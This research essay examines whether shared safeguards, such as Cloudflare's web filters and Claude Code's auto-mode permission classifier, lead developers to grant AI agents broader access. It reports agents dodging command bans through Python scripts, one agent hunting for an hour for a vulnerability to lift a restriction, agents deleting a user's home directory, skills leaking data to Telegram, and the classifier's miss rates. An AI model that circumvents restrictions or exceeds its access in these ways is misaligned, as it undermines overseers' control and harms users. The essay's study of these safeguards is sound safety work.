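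Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacks arrive at a steady rate and a team without a filter would update after three days. A filter that blocks 90% of attacks reduces the team's exposure to the equivalent of 0.3 unprotected days. If the filter leads the team to wait 14 days, exposure rises to 1.4 days, an offset ratio of about 0.4, but is still lower than the three days without a filter. If attackers find ways around the rules and the filter blocks only 50% of attacks, the same 14-day wait amounts to seven unprotected days, more than twice the exposure of updating after three days with no filter.

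A second set of React flaws could provide an imperfect comparison. In May 2026, Vercel announced that it had added no new filter rules for them because a firewall couldn't reliably block the attacks. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) also urged immediate updates, although its older rules covered some of the flaws. If the December filters had led customers to delay updates, customers should have updated faster in May. But the December flaw was exceptionally severe and got far more attention, which could also have affected how quickly they updated.

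A host could run a much better test. Vercel can see which version of the software each customer runs, and it displayed a warning to those running a vulnerable version. In a future emergency, it could protect every customer with the same filter, randomly vary how prominently the warning mentions the filter, and compare how quickly customers update.

Vercel also limited compensation, whatever customers believed, by refusing new deployments that contained the vulnerable software. A team that wanted to change anything on its site had to update first, though a site that nobody was working on could stay vulnerable behind the filter. An agent platform could similarly refuse to deploy a new version of an agent until someone had replaced an administrator's key with a narrower one.

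### The filter that took websites down

On 5 December, Cloudflare caused an outage while trying to improve its protection against the React flaw. The company wanted its firewall to inspect requests of up to a megabyte instead of 128 kilobytes, and began introducing the change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older part of Cloudflare's software.

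Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage of about 25 minutes during which affected websites returned only error messages. It says the affected customers accounted for 28% of the web traffic it handles. These customers were on its older software and had its managed security rules switched on. Customers on the same software without those rules stayed online. An unrelated change had caused a longer outage less than three weeks earlier, and the company had not yet finished the safeguards it planned after that outage.

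This is a drawback of sharing one safeguard, and an offset ratio based only on blocked attacks would miss it. It was not risk compensation, because no customer had become less careful. If thousands of websites run separate filters, a mistake in one filter takes down only one website.

Cloudflare's planned repair could make customers' own precautions more important. The company wants some of its systems to let traffic through unchecked if they receive a faulty configuration and can't return to a version that works. This keeps websites online, but a customer who has postponed an update because of the filter could lose the filter without noticing. A few minutes of unfiltered traffic may be preferable to a few minutes offline for an online shop, but stopping is probably better for an agent with an administrator's key.

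### Who has to do what

Cloud companies call the division of security work between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". In the React emergency, a customer could easily have misunderstood that division, even though Cloudflare explained it. Cloudflare said all its customers were protected automatically, but in the same announcement it told paying customers to make sure the relevant rules were switched on. Free customers had them on by default. A paying customer who read only the first paragraph could have believed the filter was on when it wasn't.

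Vercel's customers had to do more than install the update. Old copies of a website, which developers keep online for previews, might still contain the flaw after the main site was safe, so customers had to restrict access to them. Vercel also strongly encouraged anyone whose site had been online and unpatched on the afternoon of 4 December to replace its passwords and keys. An attacker might already have copied them, and neither the filter nor the update could do anything about stolen keys.

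Suppose a customer updates the main site, sees the warning disappear and stops there. An outsider who sees neglected precautions alongside a strong shared safeguard might suspect risk compensation, but the customer may not know about the old copies. Explaining exactly what remains to be done can help tell the two apart, because a confused customer will then do it, while one who has decided that the filter is good enough will not.

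Vercel's announcements don't say how many customers fell into either group, so they show that confusion was possible but not how common it was. An agent platform could use the same explanation as an easy first test. Before concluding that a classifier has made developers careless, the platform could tell them plainly that the classifier doesn't narrow their agents' credentials, and see how many then narrow those credentials themselves.

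## How broad are agents' permissions today, and why?

To judge whether a shared safeguard leads developers to grant broader permissions, researchers need to know how much access developers grant without one. The best figures come from Claude Code. By June 2026, two months before its permission classifier became the default, many users had already turned off a lot of its approval prompts. Researchers know much less about the agents that companies build for their own staff and customers.

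### What Claude Code users had allowed

Claude Code does much of its work through the shell, a program for controlling a computer with typed commands. In manual mode it asks before running most commands, but users can write rules to approve certain ones in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had used that bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

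Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, but if they are shares of rule-writers, only about 24% of active users had a very broad rule.

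A typical example, `Bash(python:*)`, lets the agent run any shell command that starts with "python" without asking. A Python program can delete files, read saved passwords, send data to a website or start other programs. Gomes and McPeak point out in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that whether a Python script is safe to run depends on what is in the file. The agent can write that file itself and then run it. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, mention reports of agents that got around a ban on one command by doing the same job from a Python script.

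A developer might write this rule so that the billing agent can add up a column of invoices. The agent could then also use any billing password it finds on the same computer.

These rules control when the agent has to ask for permission, not what it can access. Vyskočil and colleagues note that an agent on a developer's own laptop has the same access as the developer. A broad rule is therefore far more dangerous on a laptop with access to a live customer database than in an empty virtual machine. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) includes a settings file that allows every shell command but runs commands in a sandbox and blocks the agent from searching the web or reading saved keys. Counting only allow rules would place this fairly careful setup among the most reckless.

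The figure for bypassed sessions has the same problem. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends bypass mode only for isolated, disposable containers or virtual machines. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions ran in one, so some of that quarter may have been quite safe.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced Claude Code users in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

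Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It takes the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may be changing a default they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on agent autonomy from the start than those who stopped after ten.

Interruptions only partly replace approvals. An interruption can save most of a long job that is going wrong, but it comes too late if a single command has already deleted a database. Anthropic found that people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 65% of developers had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34%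 because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes Anthropic's findings as part of what prompted auto mode. If so, the rise in automatic approval can't have been a reaction to auto mode's classifier, because users were giving up approval prompts before the classifier was available.

Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude assessed nearly a million of their tool calls and judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study doesn't show how many agents had more access than they needed. An agent with an administrator's key would count as having a safeguard if it occasionally had to ask for approval.

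### What outsiders have measured

Independent researchers can rarely inspect the permissions of working agents, so they have measured related things. The closest measurement is of skills, the add-ons that people share through public marketplaces. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 skills for actions that the user's request did not authorize or require. Its software generated requests that each suspicious skill might receive, ran the skill with and without the suspect action, and had a model judge whether the skill still did the job without that action.

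The software confirmed excessive behaviour in 6,590 skills, or about 10%. One skill was supposed to chart the user's hours of concentrated work, but it also told the agent to send the report to somebody on the messaging service Telegram, along with details of the user's computer and command history. The researchers checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and estimated that about 94% of the software's verdicts were right. Most of the excess came from the skills' written instructions, not their code.

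This 10% isn't comparable with the 99.8% of GitHub workflows that had excess privileges. Wu and colleagues counted what skills did, whereas the GitHub figure is based on what workflows were allowed to do. A billing agent that holds an administrator's key but only reads invoices would have excess privileges by the GitHub measure but not by the skills measure. Wu and colleagues also gave unused skills the same weight as popular ones, and didn't separate careless developers from malicious ones.

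Agents sometimes use access they don't need, so developers can't assume that extra permissions will go unused. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a less powerful tool could handle. Most chose a more powerful tool in a noticeable share of cases, especially after a failure. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and today's models may do better.

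*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 40.55% of about 8,000 online servers offering tools to agents exposed those tools without requiring a login. This is evidence of weak access control, but it doesn't show that any agent had too much access. The lack of a login is a serious problem on a server that manages invoices, but reasonable on one that gives weather forecasts.

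Security vendors have produced much more dramatic numbers. In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 74% of 228 security and IT professionals said that agents often receive more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 74% figure also reflects respondents' opinions, since nobody checked the agents' permissions. Respondents probably knew more about how their agents log in. Agents used shared service accounts at 43% of organizations and worked under a human user's identity at 31%. Both arrangements can easily give an agent access that someone else needed for a different job.

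InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) covers a study in which companies that gave AI systems excessive access had 4.5 times as many security incidents as other companies. Teleport, which sells identity systems for agents, commissioned the study. Even if the number is right, companies that are careless about access are probably careless about other things too. Some may also have discovered the excessive access only because of an incident.

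Researchers could measure agents' permissions better with public data. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some projects publish configuration files recording what their agents may do without asking. Outsiders could count these permissions as they have counted GitHub's, but would miss any credentials stored elsewhere.

### Builders who know the risk

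*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews between February and May 2026 with 20 people who build software engineering agents. Some described teams that recognized the danger but were reluctant to add safeguards because these might make the agent perform worse. One builder said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed", and that the team dealt with failures only after they happened.

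In one of the problems the interviewees described, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability that let it bypass a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another, thousands of helper agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

These builders seem to believe that narrow permissions work. In a follow-up survey of 80 practitioners, respondents judged it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, through measures such as sandboxes and least privilege, in 80.8% of ratings. Lyu and colleagues don't count how many teams put performance first, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. But they report that builders knowingly trade safety for performance, an explanation that doesn't depend on a platform's safeguard making anyone feel protected.

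Ordinary developers who know about the dangers of agents aren't more careful with them, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Most of the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first, but it gives little support to the idea that developers grant broad permissions because nobody has warned them.

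### Why people stop asking for less

There is good evidence of prompt fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, a third said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default.

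*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in the behavior of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But they may have learned that the agents' code was usually fine, in which case some of their increased trust was justified.

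Convenience can lead to broad permissions even before users tire of approval requests. An agent that can compile a program, read the error, fix it and try again saves its user many small jobs. Most of that benefit disappears if the agent has to ask permission at every step. As one of Salerno's interviewees said, "Otherwise it kind of defeats the point of being faster". Vyskočil and colleagues, who want agents to work without interruptions, expect most developers to eventually give in and choose "allow all". They propose putting the agent in a locked-down container instead.

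How much autonomy developers give agents seems to depend more on habit than on the task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%. If developers reassessed the risk each time, the autonomy they gave would presumably vary more between activities. This may be partly because many products apply one setting to a whole session or project.

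Poor tools may also explain why agents' permissions are broad. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that current agents offer only limited control over privileges. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% of practitioners wanted finer controls. Narrow permissions can also be tedious to use. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, people who have to approve each extension of an agent's access are likely to approve a broad one just to make progress.

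Better design can help keep permission rules narrow. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), when a user clicks "always allow" for `git commit`, which saves changes, the coding agent OpenCode creates a rule for that type of command, not for everything git can do. But this approach can't narrow a rule for running Python, because the danger lies in the script being run. OpenCode also allows nearly everything inside the project folder by default.

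Growing trust in the model probably plays a part too. Nearly a third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 66% of answers about what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy mentioned reliability. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase didn't come in jumps when new models were released, which suggests that better models aren't the whole explanation. People may have come to trust the agent gradually through their own experience.

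There is less evidence on competition. One of Salerno's interviewees, who had three hours to deliver something, stopped reading the agent's code and only tested whether it worked. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were slightly more likely to accept code they didn't fully understand. Both findings concern code rather than permissions, but a rushed developer has just as much reason to give an agent administrator access.

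### Is any of it compensation?

Many practitioners say that protection makes them more willing to grant permissions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said the same when safeguards constrained risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests in these environments. These responses are the most direct support so far for risk compensation among people who use agents.

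These responses fall well short of showing that shared safeguards lead developers to give agents broader permissions. Respondents compared kinds of request and did not report what they did after a platform introduced a safeguard. An isolated environment also limits the damage an agent can do, so granting broader permissions inside it may be sensible. 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, which suggests that people relax some limits, but not others, when safeguards are in place.

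*From Delegation to Action Approval* found no sign that safeguards lead developers to give their agents more autonomy. It compared individual developers across 110 combinations of activity and safeguard, and found no significant link between safeguard use and autonomy in any of them. However, most of these safeguards were precautions that developers took themselves. Cautious developers may take more precautions and grant less autonomy, which could hide any tendency for safeguards to increase autonomy.

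The June settings data can't settle whether the auto mode classifier led users to grant broad permissions, because they don't show what users did before it existed. Auto mode was already available by then, and Anthropic was comparing auto mode sessions with manual ones in May and June. Still, the data are poor evidence that the classifier caused the broad permissions. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as `Bash(python:*)`, so someone who relies on the classifier gains nothing by writing one, and bypass mode doesn't use the classifier at all. The broad rules and bypassed sessions therefore mostly reflect decisions to let the agent work without that protection.

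Fatigue and convenience seem to explain these settings best, and poor tools add to both. Among builders, the pursuit of performance matters more. But several causes can operate at once, and when permissions should be expected to change depends on which causes are at work.

| Possible cause | Access should widen | Access should narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt fatigue | After many prompts, even if the agent has made mistakes | When prompts become rare |
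| Convenience | Wherever narrow access takes extra work | When narrow access is the easy choice |
| Poor tools | Where the product offers only broad permissions | When it offers narrower ones |
| Trust in the model | After a better model or a long run of good work | After a serious mistake |
| Competition | When deadlines are tight or rivals move faster | When the pressure eases |
| Compensation | After developers learn of a new safeguard | After they learn that it misses more than they thought |

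Fatigue and trust are hard to tell apart because both grow with experience. A researcher could compare people who have used an agent equally often but seen different numbers of permission prompts. Those who have seen more prompts should have broader rules if fatigue is responsible, while the agent's record of mistakes should matter more if trust is.

The rollout of auto mode offers a way to test whether safeguards lead developers to grant broader permissions. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026, while enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud platforms still had to switch it on. Researchers could compare how the two groups' permissions changed around that date. Enterprise customers differ in many ways, and their administrators often choose the settings, so the comparison would be reliable only if permissions in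 both groups had been following similar trends beforehand.

A study of whether shared safeguards lead developers to grant broader permissions should look at credentials, network access and connected services. Counting allow rules would be misleading, because auto mode gives people less reason to write them, whether they used to do so because they were tired of prompts or because they were in a hurry. Researchers would also have to separate access that serves a useful new purpose from access that nobody needs, perhaps with a tool such as *Aletheia* (2026), which tests whether a coding agent needs each permission its rules request.

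## What happened when a platform classifier replaced approval prompts?

Claude Code's auto mode is the closest thing so far to a test of risk compensation among people who use agents. Users had been reviewing approval prompts themselves, mostly badly, and auto mode gave that job to a classifier that Anthropic supplies to everyone. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on 24 March as a preview for the Team plan, and all users had access by 10 July. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported on 14 August that it had become the default for individual and team subscribers that day. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

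Anthropic has published good figures on how many dangerous commands the classifier stops, but almost nothing on whether users changed their agents' access after it replaced approval prompts.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why the company's billing agent adds up March invoices wrongly. Each action Claude takes goes through checks in a fixed order, described in Anthropic's *permission modes*. The developer's own rules come first. Normally, a narrow rule that allows one command, such as the one that runs the project's tests, lets it run without further checks, and a rule that forbids an action blocks it. Auto mode then allows actions it treats as safe, chiefly reading files and editing those in the project folder. Claude can read the billing code and correct the faulty sum without any review, because the developer can inspect and undo the edit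 later.

Almost everything else goes to the classifier. Say Claude now tries to run the corrected script on the live billing database. In the design Anthropic described at launch, a first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the script, the script runs; if it blocks it, a second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. The second stage reviews only what the first one blocked, so it can make the system more permissive but never stricter.

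The classifier decides what the user authorized, and its instructions set a fairly strict standard. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. By default, the classifier also blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and grants of new cloud permissions. Blocking those grants limits one route to broad access, in which the agent grants more access while solving another problem.

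The classifier does much less to limit access that the developer has already given. By default, Anthropic allows Claude to read a project's file of saved keys and send each key to the service it belongs to. If that file contains an administrator's key to the billing system, Claude can use it to look up an invoice, and no step checks whether a key with fewer permissions would do. The classifier also doesn't see what Claude's tools return, which protects it from instructions planted in a file or web page. But if Claude tries to close account 4417, the classifier can't tell whether that number came from the database or Claude made it up.

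When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Nobody can answer prompts during an unattended run, so when auto mode launched, such a run ended when it reached either limit. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

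### The first evaluation

Before launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the cases of overreach, about nine of 52.

The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Exposure would have to grow to about 15 times its original level to cancel the first stage's whole benefit, and to about 6 times to cancel the full system's. Anthropic gave up more than half of that margin to spare users hundreds of false alarms. This was probably sensible, since users tired of false alarms can switch to bypass mode, which catches almost nothing.

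With only 52 cases, nine misses are compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%, and therefore a break-even multiple of about 3 to 11. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Such mistakes could make the catch rate depend on how people behave. A developer who trusts auto mode may give Claude vaguer instructions and longer jobs, which would give the classifier more opportunities to infer permission that the developer never gave.

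The results of adversarial tests range from no successful attacks, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, to a miss rate well above 17%, in the independent *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Willison (2026), a programmer who has predicted a disaster involving coding agents, would love to believe the better results but wants more independent confirmation.

### What paid testers let through

To judge a catch rate of 83% or 89%, we need to compare it with that of the people the classifier replaced. For the August announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

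The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers therefore missed 910 and the classifier missed 116. Someone who switched from approval prompts to the classifier would need about 7.8 times as much exposure (910 / 116) for the same amount of harm to get through.

In the study, the testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Had they kept reviewing every command alongside the classifier, 110 would have been missed instead of 116. Removing human review therefore cancelled 6 of a possible 800 extra catches, an offset ratio of less than 1%. This is the most harmless form of crowding out, because the lost effort was achieving almost nothing.

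Real developers may catch more dangerous commands than these testers, who had no code or customers of their own to lose. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so the rate is a poor measure of vigilance. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, though they may reject plans for reasons other than danger. Even if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, exposure would still have to quadruple to cancel the gain.

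### Who loses by switching

How much someone gains from the classifier depends on how carefully they reviewed commands before. The table gives the break-even multiple for different people, using the classifier's miss rates from the tester study (11%) and the first evaluation (17%). Anyone with a multiple below 1 is worse off with the classifier even if nothing else changes.

| Dangerous commands the person catches | Break-even if the classifier misses 11% | Break-even if it misses 17% |
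|---|---|---|
| None (bypass mode) | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The right-hand column is rougher, because nobody has measured how often people catch the subtler cases in the first evaluation.

A reviewer who catches 90 of every 100 dangerous commands lets 10 through, while a classifier that misses 17% lets 17 through. Switching to the classifier therefore raises this reviewer's expected harm by 70%, even if their behaviour doesn't otherwise change. The classifier makes such a person safer only if they keep reviewing commands as well. Anthropic made a similar point at launch, conceding that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action. It intended auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise skip the checks.

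The tester study can't show how many careful reviewers there are, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The 143 catches could have come from a small group who catch nearly everything or from a thousand people who each catch about one in seven. But the classifier stopped all but six of those 143 commands. If the people who caught them were the careful reviewers, they would have lost little by switching to the classifier, at least with commands as blatant as these.

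### Longer runs and more work

It is much less clear whether users went on to take more risk. Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about customers, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure and the 7.8 measure different things, so the larger number doesn't show that the benefit has gone. An agent that does the same eight tasks with one interruption instead of nine has no more opportunity to cause harm than before. Some of the change also comes from the product, since auto mode removes routine prompts and, according to Anthropic, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

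A better clue is the extra 25% of code changes that business adopters ship. If each change carries the same risk as before, exposure also rises by 25%, and the classifier's misses go from 116 to 145. Those 29 extra misses cancel about 4% of the reduction from 910 to 116. To cancel all of it, the average failure would also have to do more than six times as much damage. A developer who replaced a key to one customer's invoices with an administrator's key could easily increase the potential damage by more than that, but no published figures measure how often this happens.

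The extra work needn't be riskier work, of course. People may finish more simply because they no longer wait for prompts.

Vorwerck's interviews contain some signs of greater exposure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three code changes ready by morning. Zhou says "only auto mode enables this kind of workload", and Nuro had considered it too dangerous to let agents skip the checks entirely. If that is right, the classifier made these runs possible and so increased exposure, though the gain may well justify the risk.

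Martin Emde of the payroll software company Gusto says auto mode's well-timed blocks give the team "the confidence to move quickly". That is close to a textbook description of risk compensation, though Emde mentions speed, not broader access.

Other customers kept their limits or added new ones. Zhou goes back to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code, and engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright. Chad Kunsman, also at Gusto, leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Gusto routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a gateway that keeps permissions narrow. At the healthcare company Garner Health, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

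Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are probably more careful and more satisfied than most. They still show that one person can respond by both leaving routine work unattended and watching dangerous work more closely. A measure of average autonomy would not capture the closer watching.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

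These figures don't give a reliable estimate of the offset, because the serious harm percentages cover only flagged sessions. The classifier reduced misses by a factor of 7.8 in the tester study, but serious harm was only 2.6 times less common in flagged auto mode sessions than in flagged manual ones. If those percentages applied to all sessions and behaviour explained the whole shortfall, the offset ratio would be about 0.3. But suppose the safety systems flag 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions per million, making auto mode slightly worse. If the systems flag both kinds equally often, auto mode is much better. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates.

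Users also choose which mode to work in. If many of them return to manual approval for live infrastructure, as Kunsman does, manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious harm, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, which makes this bias more likely. The opposite bias is possible if people use auto mode for long, difficult jobs and manual approval for short ones.

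To correct for this, a researcher would need to know how difficult the tasks were and what the agents could access. Anthropic has published no figures on whether users connected more services, allowed more network access or issued broader credentials after the switch.

### When a warning is reassuring

One experiment gives some idea of how users might react to seeing the classifier at work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job application led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three kinds of warning: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every response, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious.

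More forceful warnings helped people notice something wrong, which they did in 8.6% of cases with the notice, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. But among those who missed the attack, people who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported trusting the agent more than before. Some took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system. One IT professional who had missed the attack said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

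This is roughly the reaction that would lead a developer to grant more access, though the study measured trust, not permissions. It also doesn't show that the warnings caused the extra trust. The alert helped more people notice the attack, so those who still missed it may have been unusually trusting to begin with. Everyone received some kind of warning, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much trust grows just from using an agent for half an hour. The paper's group sizes are also inconsistent, at about 100 people each in the description of the design but 183, 60 and 60 in the results.

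Auto mode gives its users many such signals. Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Unlike a warning, a block prevents the action, so some added trust is justified. But each block also shows that Claude tried something it shouldn't have. One developer might conclude that the classifier works and issue a broader key, while another might decide that Claude needs a narrower one. Nobody has counted how many developers respond in each way.

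### The missing test

Anthropic gave individual and team subscribers the new default before enterprise customers, so comparing the two groups can help estimate its effect. Suppose that from July to September, the share of subscribers whose agents held a key that could change live data rose from 25% to 32%, while the share among enterprise customers rose from 20% to 22%. The rise among enterprise customers shows what was happening anyway, and subtracting it from the rise among subscribers gives an estimated effect of five percentage points.

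That comparison has to keep everyone in their original group, whichever mode they used, because otherwise careful and careless users would sort themselves into different groups. Some subscribers had already been using auto mode for months before August, and others had set their own default, which the change did not override. If the new default moved only 60% of subscribers into auto mode, a five-point difference between the groups implies a difference of about eight points among the subscribers who switched.

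Random assignment would be better still, because it would remove the differences between individual subscribers and large companies. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, and that enterprise organizations would follow after their administrators were notified. Anthropic could have randomized the order in which organizations got the change, and could still do so wherever the change hasn't happened. Some organizations would keep the old prompts a few weeks longer, as in any gradual rollout.

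Companies could also run the experiment themselves, since administrators can set the default mode centrally. They can measure the result better than Anthropic can, because their own access records show what each key is allowed to do. Anthropic can see which tools an agent calls, but it can't always tell whether a key that fetched one invoice could also have issued refunds.

The number of people needed is modest for a platform. The usual formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂, gives the size of each group as:

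n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Detecting a rise from 25% to 30% takes about 1,250 users per group. A company with 550 employees, like Garner Health, could reliably detect only a much larger rise, from 25% to about 36%.

Those 1,250 users have to be independent of one another, and colleagues who share credentials aren't. If each company contributes 20 colleagues whose choices are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), each group of users would need to be almost five times as large. That is about 6,000 people from 300 companies, which is still well within Anthropic's reach.

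Task difficulty is harder to control in real use because people may attempt different work once the prompts are gone. A laboratory experiment could give every developer the same billing assignment and randomly decide whether the agent runs with approval prompts or in auto mode. Developers could use an administrator's key immediately or spend ten minutes setting up a key limited to one customer's invoices. If the auto mode group chose the administrator's key more often, neither the difficulty of the task nor the usefulness of the extra access could explain the difference. If reminding half of that group that the classifier doesn't limit what a key can access made them choose it less often, misplaced trust would probably be part of the reason.

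A positive result wouldn't necessarily mean that the classifier had failed. If a quarter of agents already hold broad keys, giving them to the rest can at most quadruple the damage from the average failure. With 25% more work as well, exposure would rise at most fivefold. That is less than the 7.8-fold rise needed to cancel the gain in the tester study, but close to the 5.1-fold rise needed if the classifier misses 17%. The fivefold limit doesn't apply to a company whose agents all had narrow keys before the switch. Its exposure could grow a hundredfold, so a study should report such companies separately instead of averaging them with companies whose agents already held mostly broad keys.

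## What do broad permissions cost when the shared check fails?

A check that a thousand companies share can fail for all of them on the same day. Suppose each company runs a billing agent behind its own check, which has a 1% chance of failing each year. When a check fails, the agent does as much damage as its permissions allow. About ten companies suffer a loss each year. If all thousand instead rely on one platform's check, with the same 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still ten losses a year, but they come a thousand at a time, in the rare years when the shared check fails.

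An agent's permissions determine how much each failure costs. In the table, a failure costs $100,000 if the agent has an administrator's key and $1,000 if its key can only read one customer's invoices. A very bad year with separate checks has 20 failures, and more than 20 would be expected less than once in 500 years, while a very bad year with a shared check is one in which that check fails.

| Checks and keys | Average year | Very bad year |
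|---|---|---|
| Separate checks, administrator's keys | $1 million | $2 million |
| Shared check, administrator's keys | $1 million | $100 million |
| Separate checks, narrow keys | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Shared check, narrow keys | $10,000 | $1 million |

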